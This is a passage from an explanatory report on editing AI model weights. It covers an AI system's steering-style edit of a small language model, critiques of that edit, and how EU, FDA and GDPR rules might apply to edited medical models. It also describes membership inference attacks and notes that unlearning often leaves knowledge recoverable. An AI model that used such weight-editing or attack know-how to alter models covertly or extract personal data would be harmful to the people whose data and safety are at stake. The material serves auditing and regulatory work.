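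An edit would have faced the same entanglement, and anyone with the weights might have been able to reverse it. Moonshot's choice suggests why a developer releasing weights might prefer to leave material out, though it isn't evidence that Moonshot tried an edit and found it inadequate.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a smaller model

An AI system made the most widely discussed edit of 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

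Most of the original model's failures came from repeating the same few lines until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, which happened on 93% of the problems. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how Astra reduced the looping. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a passage of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. It then computed a "loop direction" u using the usual method for a steering vector, taking the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text and scaling it to length 1.

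Astra applied the direction to the weights of two MLP blocks, at layers 15 and 19. The part of a neuron's fixed output vector wⱼ that lies along u pushes the model towards looping whenever the neuron is active. Astra changed each chosen vector to

wⱼ − α(uᵀwⱼ)u.

If a neuron's vector has a component of 0.5 along u, setting α to 1 reduces that component to 0. Setting α to 6 changes it to −2.5, so the neuron suppresses looping five times as strongly as it used to promote it.

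Astra found the settings by trial and error on batches of practice problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every neuron, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every neuron, α = 2 | 43% |
| Every neuron, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The last row shows the final version, which edits only the neurons that pushed hardest towards looping on the looping text. The random-direction result is good evidence that the loop direction mattered.

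Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, object to the idea that Astra had found a new way to write weights. Every change it made was a multiple of u. If v lists those multiples, the edit adds

(v · h)u

to the residual stream at each token, where h contains the neurons' activations. This is steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on what the model is currently computing. The mathematics supports them. The update that ROME makes to a fact has the same form. An engineer can therefore build some kinds of steering into the weights, and they will then stay on for every user.

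Wang and colleagues got better results by training the part that sets the strength. Barry chose v by solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem. The solution is the smallest v that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount and moves productive tokens by no more than another set amount. No v meets every condition, so the program penalises violations. Barry also tried a loop direction taken from the model's own output instead of Astra's texts. The table shows accuracy on new problems in mathematics (the first two tests) and instruction following (IFEval).

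| Edit | Weights changed | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1% | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 68.2% | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 69.6% | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, direction from the model's output | 16,271 | 65.4% | 47.8% | 60.4% |

The linear program did about as well with an eighth of the changes, and it took minutes, while Astra took about eight hours. Its calculation also includes a limit on side effects, but the limit covers only productive reasoning of the kind Barry sampled.

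Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra worked from raw weights alone only on tiny networks of at most 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of text. The same approach failed on a small Gemma 3 model. Barry notes that this model rarely loops, so an edit had no comparable obstacle to remove.

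Astra's result shows that an AI system can now do much of the work an engineer does to edit a model. But the fault it worked on was an easy one, because a simple program can detect repetition but not racial bias in a single loan decision. The edited Qwen model still reached the token limit on about a third of the MATH-500 problems, and scores for mathematics and instruction following don't measure whether its refusals changed.

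### A changed medical model under the EU AI Act

Astra's edit changed about one weight in 6,000 and made the model six times as accurate, so a regulator can't judge an edit by its size. The main rules for medical AI mostly concern what a change does.

Suppose a company sells hospitals a model to detect collapsed lungs in chest radiographs. After release, the company discovers that the model uses chest tubes as a shortcut, so the company erases the concept of a chest tube at one layer. The rules don't mention concept erasure, so the following account of the proof this model would need is inferred from their general terms.

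Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, as software of this kind normally does. The company that puts the system on the market must manage its risks, examine its data for bias, document it, allow for human oversight and keep it appropriately accurate and robust. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone these duties.

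| System | Original date | Postponed date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Existing EU law on medical devices still covers the radiograph model during the delay. Under that law, the outside assessor has to approve changes to an approved device that could affect its safety or performance.

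The AI Act requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The edited model's purpose is still to detect collapsed lungs, so the dispute would be about compliance, mainly with the accuracy requirement.

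The damage from an edit could depend heavily on the method. In the radiograph experiment by He and colleagues, LEACE made collapsed lungs much harder for a linear probe to detect, while erasure within each diagnosis did far less damage. Those were research models, but a company that saw the LEACE result in its product could hardly argue that the edit had left accuracy unaffected. It would need results from before and after the edit on patients whose images weren't used to compute it, with separate figures for patients with and without tubes. It would also need to show that the edit had removed the shortcut, for instance by checking that treated and untreated patients with the same condition got similar scores.

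The company could try to plan the edit in advance. The Act exempts changes that the provider determined beforehand and described in the technical documentation, but that exemption refers to systems that continue to learn after release, so a one-off erasure doesn't fit it well. The company has a better argument under the definition of a substantial modification, which excludes any change the provider foresaw in the original assessment. The documents would probably have to identify the concept, the method and the tests that the edited model must pass, rather than vaguely promise to remove unwanted concepts.

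If the hospital makes a substantial edit itself, it takes on the provider's duties. This could be a strong deterrent, since fixing one fault might make the hospital responsible for documenting the whole system.

A different test, based on computing power, applies to general-purpose models. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original. Erasure, steering and fact editing use a tiny fraction of that. A hospital could change an open language model's behaviour as drastically as Astra changed Qwen's without reaching the threshold, but the high-risk duties would still apply if it used the model for emergency triage.

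To compute an edit that erases race from a model's representations, an engineer needs data labelled by race. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. A company would have to explain why data without those labels, or artificial data, would not be enough. Karvonen and Marks computed their directions from invented scenarios, so a regulator might reasonably ask why a hiring company couldn't do the same.

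None of this requires a company to prove that a concept has been removed from the model's internals. Testing the model's decisions might satisfy an assessor, although Tripathy and Buckmann argue, based on their mortgage results, that the internals should be audited too.

### Planning an edit with the FDA

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for planned changes. A 2022 law lets manufacturers include a *predetermined change control plan* when they apply to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again, as long as the device stays within its intended use. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

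A plan has three parts, and for the radiograph model they might look like this:

- The *description of modifications* would state that the company may erase the concept of a chest tube at a named layer, and whether it will do so for every hospital or separately for each.
- The *modification protocol* would set out the data, the erasure method, the tests, the pass marks and the way the company will release the update.
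- The *impact assessment* would weigh the benefit of removing the shortcut against the risk of missing collapsed lungs, and consider how the edit might interact with other planned changes.

The pass marks matter most because the company has to choose them before it sees the result. Suppose it promises that AUC among patients without tubes will fall by no more than 0.05. In He and colleagues' experiment, LEACE lowered this AUC by 0.078 and would have failed, while erasure within each diagnosis lowered it by 0.032 and would have passed. Under the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer should record a failure and not release the change.

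The company would also need enough cases. If a test finds no failures among n patients, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that the edited model makes a particular serious error in fewer than 1% of cases, the company would need to test it on about 300 relevant patients without any such error. He and colleagues had only 170 images that showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so even if the model made no errors on them, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.8%.

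If the company discovered the shortcut only after authorisation, its plan would probably not cover the erasure. The company would then have to decide whether the edit could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. If it could, and the device had reached the market through the FDA's usual clearance route, the company would need to submit a new application. It would be hard to present the edit as minor, because its purpose is to change how the model reaches a diagnosis.

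A plan of this kind suits concept erasure better than emergency fixes, because the manufacturer knows the erasure method in advance and can recompute the edit as new data arrives. The manufacturer also has to repeat its tests on the version it will release, after any compression or further training, since several kinds of edit have failed after those steps.

### Erasing a person's data from a model

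The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when an organisation relied on their consent to use it and they withdraw that consent. The organisation normally has a month to respond. The right has exceptions, including some for public health and research, so a hospital wouldn't have to grant every request.

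Erasing a concept doesn't meet a request to delete personal data. Suppose a patient whose radiograph helped train the model makes such a request. The chest-tube edit changes how the model represents tubes in everyone's images, but it doesn't remove what the model learned from this patient. The company would have to delete the patient's stored image and deal with the trained weights separately.

Whether the weights contain personal data depends on the model. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the training subjects' data directly from it or obtain that data, deliberately or by accident, through queries. Regulators should consider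 all the means of doing so that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The company could support a claim of anonymity by attacking its own model. One method is a *membership inference* attack, which tries to tell whether a particular radiograph was in the training data. Unusually high confidence on that radiograph may be a clue. The company would compare the attack's success on patients in the training set with its success on similar patients who were never in it. Other attacks try to reconstruct an image or deduce something about a patient. The Board's opinion lists several kinds of attack, and a claim based on testing only one would be weak.

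If the attacks succeed, the company might try unlearning, which the Board mentions as a technique developers could assess when people complain that a model has memorised their data. It would be difficult to prove that unlearning worked for one patient. The edited model might score that patient's image like an unfamiliar one, but scores for unfamiliar images vary widely, so a single score proves little. Retraining without the image would provide much stronger evidence but cost much more.

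The tests a company needs also depend on how outsiders can access the model. If the weights stay on the company's servers, outsiders can only send queries, so query-based tests may cover the realistic threats. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can examine or retrain them. The company should then include relearning tests, because most of the unlearning methods Shone and Dunlap examined seemed to hide knowledge that was still in the weights.

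The same reasoning applies if the hospital sends edited representations of its patients to other institutions. The hospital couldn't call those records anonymous based on the edit alone, because some chest-tube attacks still worked after LEACE.

If the edit fails, the company could lose the whole model. A regulator can order a company that trained a model on personal data unlawfully to erase the data concerned or, if lesser measures are not enough, the model itself.
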